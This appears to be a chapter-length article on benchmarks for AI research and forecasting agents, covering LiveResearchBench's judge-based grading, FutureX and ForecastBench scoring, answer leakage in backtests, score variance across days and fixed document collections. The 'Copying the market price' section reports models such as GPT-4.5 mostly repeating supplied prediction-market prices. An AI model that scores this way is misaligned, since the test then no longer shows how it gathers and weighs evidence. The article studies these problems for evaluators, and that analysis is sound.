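*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 systems on 100 tasks that call for a full research report, an even more open request than a shopping list. Wang and colleagues, from Salesforce and two American universities, presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

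In one task, the user asks about the size and growth of the US electric car market and how Tesla, BYD, Volkswagen and Ford compare. The question contains a placeholder for the year, which the tester's software fills in on the day of the test, so the same question requires 2025 figures one year and 2026 figures the next. Another task asks for a comparison of six music services "as of now".

Experts wrote the questions after a survey of what people would ask a research agent. Two research models then suggested points to clarify, and the experts used these to specify the scope, the intended reader and the format. Without such details, two good reports could answer different questions. GPT-5 then wrote a checklist for each question, and people corrected it. The whole process took more than 1,500 hours.

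The placeholder changes some tasks much more than others. One task is to write a history of artistic styles from ancient civilizations "up to the present", with the date inserted after that phrase. A model could write nearly all of that report from memory, and a new date would change only the last few paragraphs. Closed-book runs would show which of the 100 tasks depend on current information.

The public version of *LiveResearchBench* has 80 questions and 543 checklist items. By default, the software loads the questions with 2025 filled in, and testers have to switch on a live mode to get the current date. A tester who uses the default in December 2026 will therefore ask about the car market in 2025, a fixed past period, rather than the current market.

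### Six ways to grade a report

Judge models that give each report a single mark often disagree with people. Wang, Ming and colleagues first had the judges rate reports on a scale up to 10, with a description of what each score meant. The judges agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once a model had rated a report as good overall, it rarely checked closely for errors. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues reported under 50% agreement on a scale of 1 to 5.

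They therefore split the grading into six measures, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the reports separately for the first five.

| Measure | How the judges grade it | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every report | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Yes-or-no questions written for each task | 100% |
| Consistency | List contradictions within the report; points come off for each pair | 82.0% |
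| Citation association | List claims without a suitable source; points come off in the same way | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Compare the report with one by Open Deep Research, in both orders | 92.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Open the cited pages and check whether they support the claims | 87.1% |

Coverage is the measure most closely tied to the question, but it is a poor check on whether the information is current. The checklist for the car-market question has eight items, such as whether the report discusses the size of the market and whether it identifies the carmakers' main models. Only one item mentions the year. An agent that used last year's figures throughout, labelled as such, would fail that item but could pass the other seven and score 87.5%. The judge sees only the question, the checklist and the report, so it cannot look up the true size of the market, and a report that gave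 an invented figure for the right year could pass all eight items.

A checklist average also doesn't distinguish a report that covers every topic briefly from one that covers a few in detail. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer test for professional research, records where each check belongs in a tree of related facts and reports breadth and depth of coverage separately.

Counting errors has a different drawback, which is that it penalises long reports. Suppose two agents each leave 5% of their claims uncited. The agent that makes 40 claims has two uncited claims and scores 90, while the agent that makes 200 has ten and scores 50. Dividing the number of errors by the number of claims would remove this effect.

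### What the agreement figures mean

The agreement figures for presentation and coverage are less impressive than they look. A person first answered each checklist question, then read the judges' answers and explanations and chose the judge that came closest. The 98.3% is the share of cases in which the person chose Gemini, GPT-5 or both. Because the questions are yes-or-no, one judge must be right whenever the two disagree, so the pair can fail this test only when both are wrong.

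For presentation, the person agreed with Gemini 95% of the time and with GPT-5 85% of the time. The final score averages the two judges, so when they disagree, the report gets half a point instead of one or zero. The averaged score therefore gives about 90% of the right credit, not 98.3%. The two judges agreed with each other on 83.6% of the presentation questions and 89.4% of the coverage questions, so disagreements are fairly common.

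For consistency and citation association, the figures instead measure how many of the problems reported by the judges were real. People checked 128 reported problems of each kind and accepted 82% of the consistency problems and 85.9% of the citation association problems. These figures don't measure how many problems the judges missed. To measure that, people could plant known contradictions in some reports and count how many the judges find.

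The 92.5% for depth comes from 40 comparisons on which three candidate judges disagreed. It again counts cases in which the person preferred Gemini or GPT-5. On 40 other comparisons, where all three judges agreed, the person agreed with them 95% of the time. The researchers dropped the third candidate, Claude 4 Sonnet, which matched people less well.

### Good coverage, weak citations

The table shows seven of the 17 systems. The average covers the first four measures. The last column shows how often each system's report beat Open Deep Research's report on depth, excluding ties. Its figures come from Wang and colleagues' project page.

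| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Citation association | Average | Wins on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 | – |
| GPT-5 with web search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 28.4% |
| Deerflow+, using GPT-5 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.3% |
| Grok-4 Heavy | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 | 6.1% |
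| Gemini Deep Research | 62.1 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 55.2% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 51.9 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 44.9 | 61.6 | 0.5% |

Some systems did well on one measure and poorly on another, which the average score doesn't show. Grok-4 Heavy covered the most topics but almost always lost on depth, which fits the researchers' description of most systems as "deep searchers" rather than deep researchers. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the third-highest coverage of the 17 systems but the lowest score for citation association. That low score may be partly due to how the judges count errors, since it wrote some of the longest reports.

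Wang, Ming and colleagues conclude that teams of agents, which divide the work among several models, do best on average. The scores in their table average 71.3 for the four teams and about 65 for each kind of single agent. But GPT-5 by itself scored 73.1, between the two teams built on it. Dividing the work improved GPT-5's citations and presentation but lowered its coverage by about 20 points, so the teams' higher average may mostly reflect which models they used.

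The three systems with the highest averages are all based on GPT-5, which also wrote the first drafts of the checklists and was one of the two judges. GPT-5 may simply have been the best model available, but comparing the two judges' scores for these systems would show whether it scored its own reports too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other judge, came last of the 17, so being a judge did not guarantee a high score.

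Citation accuracy is the only one of the six measures for which the judge opens web pages, and it isn't part of the average. The researchers measured it for three of the stronger systems on two kinds of task. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

| System | Wide information search: all errors | Of which unsupported claims | Market analysis: all errors | Of which unsupported claims |
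|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 65.0 | 43.8 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 47.0 | 33.4 | 74.2 | 61.5 |
| Open Deep Research | 29.9 | 19.7 | 91.9 | 68.4 |

The remaining errors are links that don't work or lead to irrelevant pages. The counts are high partly because a claim with five sources, none of which supports it, counts as five errors. Without the total number of citations, readers also can't calculate what share were bad. Open Deep Research had the best citation association of the three and the most errors on market analysis, perhaps because an agent that attaches more links has more chances to attach a wrong one.

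In LiveResearchBench, an agent can attach a useless link to every figure in its report and still get a high average. Mind2Web 2 would grade such a report much more harshly, because an agent usually loses all the credit for an item if its price is unsupported.

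## Questions about events that have not happened yet

All the tests so far ask about things that are already true when the agent starts searching, so the answers can leak. Questions about the future avoid this because there is no outcome to memorise or find until, for example, the imaginary museum opens its new sculpture hall or misses its deadline.

In each round of such a test, the testers collect questions, and the agents search the web and submit predictions by a deadline before the events happen. The testers store the predictions so that nobody can change them, wait for the events, look up the outcomes and calculate the scores. The deadline prevents agents from looking up the outcomes, but they can still find and copy other people's predictions.

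### FutureX

*FutureX* (2025), a test from ByteDance and several universities, draws its questions from 195 websites, including news sites, stock exchanges, film charts and prediction markets, where people bet on events. For most sites, a language model drafted question templates and a person chose the best. One template is a question about the highest price of a stock on a given date, and a program fills in a new stock and date each time. This produces about 500 questions a week.

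Each agent has up to 30 minutes to answer a question on the day it opens, and the outcome is known within a week. After the event's date has passed, a program checks the source website up to four times a day and a model extracts the answer. This process works for more than 97% of questions. An agent that is offline on the day a question opens can't answer it later.

The questions have four levels of difficulty, which count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score. The first two levels offer a list of options. The other two are open-ended, with the most changeable values at level 4. If an agent predicts the number p, the true value is y, and σ is the standard deviation of that value over the past seven days, the score is

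max(0, 1 − ((y − p) / σ)²)

When σ is 2, a prediction that is off by 1 earns 0.75, and one that is off by 2 or more earns nothing.

FutureX's first results, from July and August 2025, covered eight models without search and 17 agents with it. Grok-4 with search came first. By March 2026, FutureX was taking predictions every Wednesday, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), which introduced an agent called Milkyway. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists Milkyway first, with a score of 60.9. Four other agents built on the same model, GPT-5.4, scored between 45.3 and 57.5. This again suggests that the software around the model matters, although these scores come from a single week.

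Forty professionals from accounting firms, consultancies and investment banks answered 300 FutureX questions in 2025. They beat the agents on three of the four levels. Some models did better than the professionals at level 2, perhaps because those questions had many options and people didn't compare them all. The people and the agents answered somewhat different questions. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no newer human comparison.

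### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires probabilities instead of single answers. It releases a new set of questions every two weeks, originally 1,000 per set and now 500. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program writes the other half from public datasets. One of the program's questions is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month.

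The dataset questions resolve on fixed dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. Market questions resolve when the website settles them, and until then the test grades each forecast against the latest market price. Scores update every night.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that an October 2025 update split the results into two leaderboards. The baseline board is for models without tools, and the tournament board allows any method, including live search. One leading tournament entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Other tournament entries don't search, so the board as a whole isn't a ranking of web-search agents.

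### The Brier score and the no-change guess

ForecastBench grades forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o:

(f − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. An agent gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

Suppose ten museums each plan to open a new hall by a certain date, and an agent gives each a 30% chance of doing so. The simplest baseline is to assume that nothing will change, which gives each a 0% chance. If a hall opens by the date, the agent scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the baseline scores 1. If it doesn't, the agent scores 0.09 and the baseline scores 0.

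Suppose an agent gives each of ten halls a 30% chance of opening, and forecasts are graded by Brier score, where lower is better. If three halls open, the agent averages 0.21 and beats the no-change guess that none will open, which averages 0.30. If only one opens, the same forecasts average 0.13 and lose to the no-change guess, which averages 0.10. Even if 30% was exactly right for every hall and the openings were independent, one or none would open about 15% of the time, and the better forecaster would lose.

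More questions reduce the role of luck. With 100 questions like the one about the hall, the agent would lose less than one time in a thousand. But this works only if the questions are fairly independent. A sudden market crash, for example, could spoil a hundred forecasts of share prices on the same day.

The no-change guess can be hard to beat, because many things stay the same from one week to the next. FutureX gives partial credit of up to 0.8 for a ranking, in proportion to the number of correct items. An agent that copies last week's list of the top ten films would therefore score 0.64 if eight of them were still there. None of the 25 entries in the first FutureX results was a program that just repeated the latest values. Adding one would take almost no effort and show how much of a score requires forecasting.

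The answers to some questions about the future depend mostly on what has already happened. ForecastBench's round of September 28, 2025 included a question on whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June 2 and September 30. With two days left, an agent mainly needed to find out how many such casualties had already occurred.

### Copying the market price

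Prediction markets are quite accurate, so an agent can score well by finding the market's price and submitting that as its forecast. ForecastBench supplies a price from about ten days before the deadline on its tournament board. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had mostly repeated these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

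*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much copying improves scores. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. The table shows index scores for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
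| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Human superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the supplied price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Tested individually, Cassi and the superforecasters beat it (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus singled them out because earlier articles had compared them, which makes those two results more credible than if they had been picked as the best of 527.

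A good forecaster may independently reach a number close to the market price, so a close match doesn't prove copying. Copying is also reasonable for someone who just wants an accurate forecast. But it needs only one successful search, so a high score may be a poor measure of how well an agent gathers and weighs evidence.

Leaving the market price out of the prompt won't stop an agent from searching for it and copying it. Testers can instead publish the score that copying the price would get next to the agents' scores, as Dominus recommends, or use questions that no market covers.

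### Agents against human forecasters

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues asked 39 superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate predictions, to answer 200 ForecastBench questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best model. By April 2026 the humans' lead had fallen to 0.017, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench.

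In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others). These results don't rule out a real gap in either direction.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts were two years old, while the machines had kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. The newest agents and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges this and announced a new human round for autumn 2026. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have published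 the results.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and bots more directly, because it asks both the same questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points either way, so either team could be better. People still took the top four individual places.

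The best AI systems are now probably close to expert human forecasters on short-term questions like these. The evidence is stronger for teams of bots than for any single agent.

All such results arrive late. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds an entry to the tournament board, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. Its preliminary board ranks entries after about ten days, but these early rankings can change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, and only one still did in April. One advantage of the delay is that developers can't quickly adjust an agent to raise its score.

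### Separating search from judgement

An agent can fail to predict an event because it missed an important report, or because it found the report and drew the wrong conclusion. Running the same model with and without search, on the same questions and the same day, shows how much searching improves its predictions.

Karger and colleagues (2024) found no benefit from adding news articles to market prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 with prices alone and 0.127 with both, a difference well within the noise. However, their system retrieved and summarised articles in a fixed sequence and didn't choose each search based on what it had read. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes effective search as arguably the most important part of forecasting.

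On the two easier levels of FutureX, a ByteDance model without search beat several agents that could search, but at level 3, agents with tools did much better than models without them. Many of these comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of search.

FutureX also retested agents on about 30 of the easier events a week after the outcomes were known. Agents then only had to find the answers, as with ordinary time-bounded questions. Grok-4 did best. Tencent's Hunyuan was good at finding outcomes but much worse at predicting them, which the paper takes as a sign of weak reasoning. With 30 questions, each score has a standard error of up to nine points, so only large differences mean much.

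Combining the two methods would be more informative. Suppose that before the events, a model gets 40% of questions right without search and 55% with it, and that after the events it gets 90% right with search. Search improved its forecasts by 15 points, and the 10% it missed afterwards point to weak searching or misreading. The remaining 35 points could come from poor judgement or from events that nobody could have foreseen. Giving human forecasters the same questions would help tell these apart.

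### Past events treated as future ones

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so testers often ask agents to answer questions about past events as if those events had not happened yet. This method, called backtesting, gives results immediately, but the answers already exist and can leak to the agent.

A model asked to predict a past event may already have learned the outcome in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. Using only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff helps, though announced cutoffs are approximate.

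Search can leak the answers to past questions, because El Lahib and colleagues found that date filters often let through pages published after the cutoff. Testers can instead give agents a stored collection of old pages, but *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that this prevents agents from searching the web freely, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

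Even the choice of questions can give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shuts down. Testers who write questions from later news reports will rarely ask about the company, because few of those reports mention it. A forecaster working before the shutdown could have faced many questions about the company's future and would probably have got some wrong.

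A question's deadline can leak its answer in a similar way. Suppose a tester in December 2026 backtests agents on whether the museum's sculpture hall will open by June 1, 2027, and already has an answer to grade them against. That answer is almost certainly yes, because a no normally couldn't be confirmed until June. An agent that noticed this could answer correctly without knowing anything about the museum. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends using only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed any possible outcome.

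## Comparing agents tested at different times

Fresh questions and changing answers make scores harder to compare over time. Suppose an agent scores 40% on a live test in March and its successor scores 46% on the same test in September. The new agent may be better at searching, but the testers may also have replaced some of the questions, the answers may have become easier to find, or the search engine may rank pages differently. The difference could also be due to chance.

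### How much scores change from day to day

Results from RT-QA, whose answers a program computes at test time, indicate the size of the problem. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave the same questions to the same eight models on six consecutive days. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Date | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | GLM-4.7 | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
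|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 10 | 46.9 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 | 30.1 | 24.5 |
| Jan 11 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 41.5 | 36.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 |
| Jan 12 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 44.7 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Jan 13 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| Jan 14 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 40.7 | 36.6 | 41.0 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| Jan 15 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 40.9 | 45.9 | 41.6 | 38.4 | 36.3 | 35.6 |

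The largest change is DeepSeek's rise from 30.1% to 41.6% between January 10 and 11, or from about 96 right answers out of 320 to about 133. To judge whether chance could explain it, we can start by treating the two days as separate samples of n questions. If the scores are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of their difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For DeepSeek, the standard error of the difference is √(0.301 × 0.699/320 + 0.416 × 0.584/320), or about 3.8 points. The rise of 11.5 points is about three standard errors. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least that large would occur about once in 450 comparisons.

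But DeepSeek answered the same questions on both days, so it makes more sense to compare its results question by question. Suppose b questions went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong. The net gain is b − c, and if the changes are due only to chance, its standard error is √(b + c).

We can calculate from the daily scores that b − c was about 37, but we can't calculate b + c. If 59 questions improved and 22 got worse, the standard error is √81, or 9 questions, and the gain is 4.1 standard errors. If 91 improved and 54 got worse, it is only 3.1, about the same as before. Some questions are surely easier than others on any day, so DeepSeek probably got many of the same ones right both times. Pairing would then make the rise look less like chance.

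However, some of the questions are closely related, which has the opposite effect. The harder versions of a question use the same program and web page as the direct version, so the 320 questions use only about 154 programs. When a page is easy to find, the agent may get all the versions right. If the agent always got either all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the standard error would be 5.4 points instead of 3.8, and the rise would be only 2.1 standard errors.

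The rise is also the largest of 40 day-to-day changes in the table, five for each of eight models. With 40 independent comparisons, there is about a 9% chance that at least one reaches three standard errors by luck. So the rise is no longer very surprising if we treat the days as separate samples, though it would still be surprising if the paired figure is above four standard errors.

All eight models scored higher on January 11 than on January 10, which suggests a shared cause, such as easier answers or better search results. The seven models other than DeepSeek rose by 2.6 points on average. DeepSeek rose by about 9 points more than that, a difference of a little over two standard errors.

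The rest of the table suggests that chance doesn't explain all the changes. Five of the 40 are larger than two standard errors, when we would expect about two by chance, and all five belong to DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-5.2. The median change is only 2.1 points, slightly less than separate samples would produce. So most models gave fairly steady results, while the results of a few sometimes changed a lot.

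Zhou and colleagues blame lazy retrieval, in which an agent reads only the excerpts in the search results and so depends on whether the search engine happens to show the answer that day. This is plausible, but all the agents used the same search tool, so it would explain DeepSeek's result only if DeepSeek relied on excerpts much more than the others did. If lazy retrieval is the cause, DeepSeek's logs should show that it never opened a page for most of the questions it newly got right on January 11.

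DeepSeek probably did unusually well on January 11, but the model may not have changed. Its score fell to 33.9% the next day. A developer who had released an update on the morning of January 11 could easily have attributed the rise to it.

### Running agents at the same hour

The simplest remedy is to run all the agents at the same time. GPT-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek on both January 10 and January 11. But a tester who had run GPT-5.2 only on January 10 and DeepSeek only on January 11 would have seen DeepSeek ahead by 3.4 points (41.6% to 38.2%).

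Running agents at the same hour keeps the web and the right answers nearly the same for each, but the agents' searches still vary randomly. GPT-5.2's lead over DeepSeek ranged from 0.6 to 10.8 points over the six days, even though Zhou and colleagues always compared the two on the same day. Testers can repeat the runs to reduce the effect of this randomness.

Suppose an agent always gets 100 of 320 questions right, always gets 140 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 80. It averages 44%, but luck on those 80 gives a single run a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging four runs halves this to 0.7 points. The difference between two such agents' scores would then have a standard error of 1 point instead of 2.

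Repeated runs don't make up for having few questions. In the same example, a different set of 320 similar questions would give a somewhat different score, with a standard error of 2.4 points however many times the agent takes the test. This uncertainty matters for claims about how well an agent searches in general, but less for the claim that one agent did better than another on these particular questions.

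Four repeat runs within an hour mostly measure the agent's randomness, and a temporary search engine problem would affect all of them. Runs spread over several days also capture changes in the web. DeepSeek's six-day average of 35.1% is therefore a much better guide to its ability than its score on January 11.

### Overlap runs when the questions change

Testers can't rely on running agents at the same time if one agent took the test six months ago and they have since replaced the questions. They can instead use an overlap run, in which the same agents take both the old and the new version. The table gives an invented example with two agents.

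| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A in March | 60% | – |
| Agent A in September | 64% | 50% |
| Agent B in September | 69% | 55% |

The overlap run shows that B beats A by five points on both versions. Without it, a leaderboard would list A at 60% and B at 55%, and B would look worse. A's score on the old questions rose by four points between March and September, perhaps because of luck, leaked answers or better search results. In September, A scored 14 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones.

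Adding 14 points to every score on the new questions would be a mistake, because an agent that relied on memory for the old questions might drop by 25 points, and one that searches better by only five. Testers therefore need several agents in the overlap run, preferably of different kinds. They should also check the logs for copied answers, since the old questions have had more time to leak.

Errors add up when testers link many versions this way. If each link has a standard error of two points and the errors are independent, a comparison across four refreshes has a standard error of four points. The method also only works if the old agents still run. Companies withdraw models and sometimes change them without changing the name, so it helps to include at least one model whose weights the testers have downloaded.

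### A stored collection of documents

Testers can avoid much of this work by having agents search a fixed set of documents instead of the live web, as BrowseComp-Plus does with about 100,000 documents. To build it, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and answers from BrowseComp and had it find web pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 of the 1,266 questions because o3 didn't provide evidence, and another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages, and 830 questions passed.

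The researchers also added documents to the collection that would distract an agent. They used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each of these, and downloaded up to 100 results per search.

With the documents fixed, researchers can change only the search engine. GPT-5 got 55.9% of the questions right with BM25, an older search method that matches words. It got 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a language model to match meanings. If a search company made a similar improvement to its live service, an unchanged agent would appear to improve by about 14 points.

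A better search engine doesn't help all agents equally. Claude Opus 4 scored 15.5% with BM25 and 36.1% with the newer method, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.0% and 28.7%. Gemini's lead with BM25 could be chance, but Opus gained about twice as many points. So by comparing two agents at the same hour, we learn which is better with the current search engine, but the order might be different with another one.

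Chen, Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to search, it got 14.6% right with BM25 and 35.4% with the newer method, so its main difficulty was evidently finding the documents. Live tests can rarely separate finding documents from using them so clearly, because nobody has a complete list of the useful pages.

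### How much easier is a small collection?

The main drawback is that the collection is less realistic than the web. It has only about 120 documents per question, and the researchers chose them because of the questions. To see whether size mattered, they added other web documents to bring the total to 9.77 million. The paper describes this as roughly 10 times larger, but by its own figures it is about 97 times. With the newer search method, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and Search-R1's from 10.4% to 8.3%. The researchers concluded that the small collection was good enough for comparing systems. But these two models usually searched fewer than two times per question, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search 20 times.

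Newer results suggest that the original collection has become too easy for strong agents. In *CORE*, published in November 2026, Vuong, Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with three sets of questions and documents. The table shows GPT-5.4's results with their own search software.

| Questions | Documents | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 from BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 web documents | 94.9% | 16.8 |
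| 232 from BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6.1 million Wikipedia articles | 51.3% | 41.7 |
| 57 from BrowseComp-Plus | 553 million web documents | 68.4% | 27.2 |

The largest collection is Nvidia's ClimbMix, which developers use to train language models. Its makers didn't choose the documents to suit the questions, so it is more like the web. *CMASS* (2026) describes a set of search tests built on ClimbMix and points out that researchers can use the collection without paying for a commercial search service. They can also compare what a model remembers from training on these documents with what it finds by searching them.

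The drop from 94.9% to 68.4% probably doesn't accurately measure the effect of collection size, because the two scores cover different questions. The 68.4% is for the 57 questions for which ClimbMix contained evidence for every step, and these may be easier or harder than the other 773. GPT-5.4's score on the same 57 questions with the small collection would allow a direct comparison. The 68.4% also has a standard error of about six percentage points because it is based on so few questions. Size can't be the only factor, since GPT-5.4 did worst on Wikipedia, the middle-sized collection.

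Even when the documents are fixed, a model's score can differ with the software that connects it to them. On the 830 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9% with three different systems. The highest-scoring system, from Vuong and colleagues, returns only the most relevant part of each passage, which leaves the model more room for further searches. A fair comparison of models has to use the same software for all of them.

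A stored collection also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. Without tools, Tongyi DeepResearch, a model with about 30 billion parameters, got only 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions right, but MiniMax M2.5 could answer far more. Later models may have seen more copies of the questions. New leaks can't enter the collection, but any leaked page that the researchers downloaded in 2025 would still be there.

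Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed collections don't capture how the open web changes. An agent can do well on one without having to notice that a page is out of date or get past a page that won't load.

### Perplexity's dated copies of the web

Perplexity introduced Time Machine as a compromise in November 2026. It lets a user set a cutoff date up to 365 days in the past and returns stored copies of web pages from before that date, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026). An agent can therefore search a collection much closer to the whole web without the pages changing between runs.

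Suppose a developer changes an agent's instructions and its score falls by five points. The developer can run both versions with the same cutoff date, such as November 1. If the gap remains after several runs, new web pages can't be the cause. If it disappears, the original drop probably came from changes to the web or from chance.

Perplexity also tested Time Machine on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. AI in Testing Daily reports a score of 0.94 with the live web and 0.77 with Time Machine, but doesn't say what the score measures or how many questions there were. Higher is presumably better. If the events were already over, an agent on the live web could look up the outcomes, so it should have done better than an agent that couldn't. If these were Brier scores, where lower is better, it would have done worse.

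If the score is accuracy, using the live web instead of dated pages raised it by 17 percentage points, from 0.77 to 0.94, and much of that gain would come from looking up results instead of predicting them. The lower score with dated pages suggests that Time Machine hid many of the outcomes, but not necessarily all of them, because an agent that could see only some would also score below 0.94. The 0.77 is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the score for always choosing the market's favourite on the cutoff date.

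Automated checks provide more direct evidence. AI in Testing Daily reports that nearly 99% of pages had a snapshot date and that leakage from after the cutoff was under 0.5%. If the leakage figure is a share of pages, it is far lower than the 27% to 46% that El Lahib and colleagues found with Google's date filter, though the two studies may define leakage differently. Even at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that opens 20 pages per question would encounter a leak on up to 10% of questions if the leaks were spread at random.

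Time Machine limits what an agent can find but doesn't remove what its model learned in training. In December 2026, the earliest possible cutoff is December 2025. A model whose training data runs to January 2026 may have learned the outcomes of some events from just after that cutoff.

The 365-day limit also means that nobody could repeat a test with a cutoff of December 1, 2026 after December 1, 2027, unless the testers had saved the search results. Even before then, Perplexity could change how it ranks the stored pages. Testers can detect this by sending the same searches every month and checking whether the same pages come back in the same order.

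Stored pages also work poorly for some real tasks, such as checking whether a hotel has a room available or finding today's news.

### An invented future

In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (March 2026), Chen, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto describe a test that replaces both the web and the facts. They reasoned that models can't have memorised events that another model has just made up.

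Each question starts with two real names from the same field, such as Manchester United and Borussia Dortmund. A language model writes a question about their future, and another model invents the facts needed to answer it. One question is which of these two clubs gets more playing time from players under 21 who move directly between them in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. In the invented world, Ethan Graham plays 1,830 minutes for Dortmund and Milos Petrovic plays 540 for United, so the answer is Dortmund.

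Gemini 3 Pro checked the facts for contradictions and tried three times to answer each question from them. These checks removed 392 of the 2,000 questions and left 1,608 in 19 fields.

During the test, a third model, Qwen3-235B, replaces the search engine. It receives the question, the invented facts and the agent's query, and writes four short news items. If the query asks for a single fact that exists in this invented world, at least one item must include it. If the query combines several things, such as a comparison of the two clubs' signings, the model deliberately writes four useless items. The agent therefore has to break the question into small parts to find the answer.

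The researchers tested the models in three ways: with all the facts and no search, with search and advice on how to write narrow queries, and with search but no advice. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models got right, and the share of the needed facts they found when they searched without advice.

| Model | All facts supplied | Search with advice | Search without advice | Facts found without advice |
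|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 33.2 | 19.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 12.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4 | 19.1 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

MindWatcher, which did best, is the researchers' own model. Every model given the facts did far better than when it had to search for them, so finding the facts was the main difficulty, as it was for GPT-4.1 on BrowseComp-Plus. Chen, Shen and colleagues conclude that agents often stop searching too early and don't learn from their successful queries. The evidence that they stop too early is fairly good, since Qwen3-32B made only about two searches per question, even on the hardest ones.

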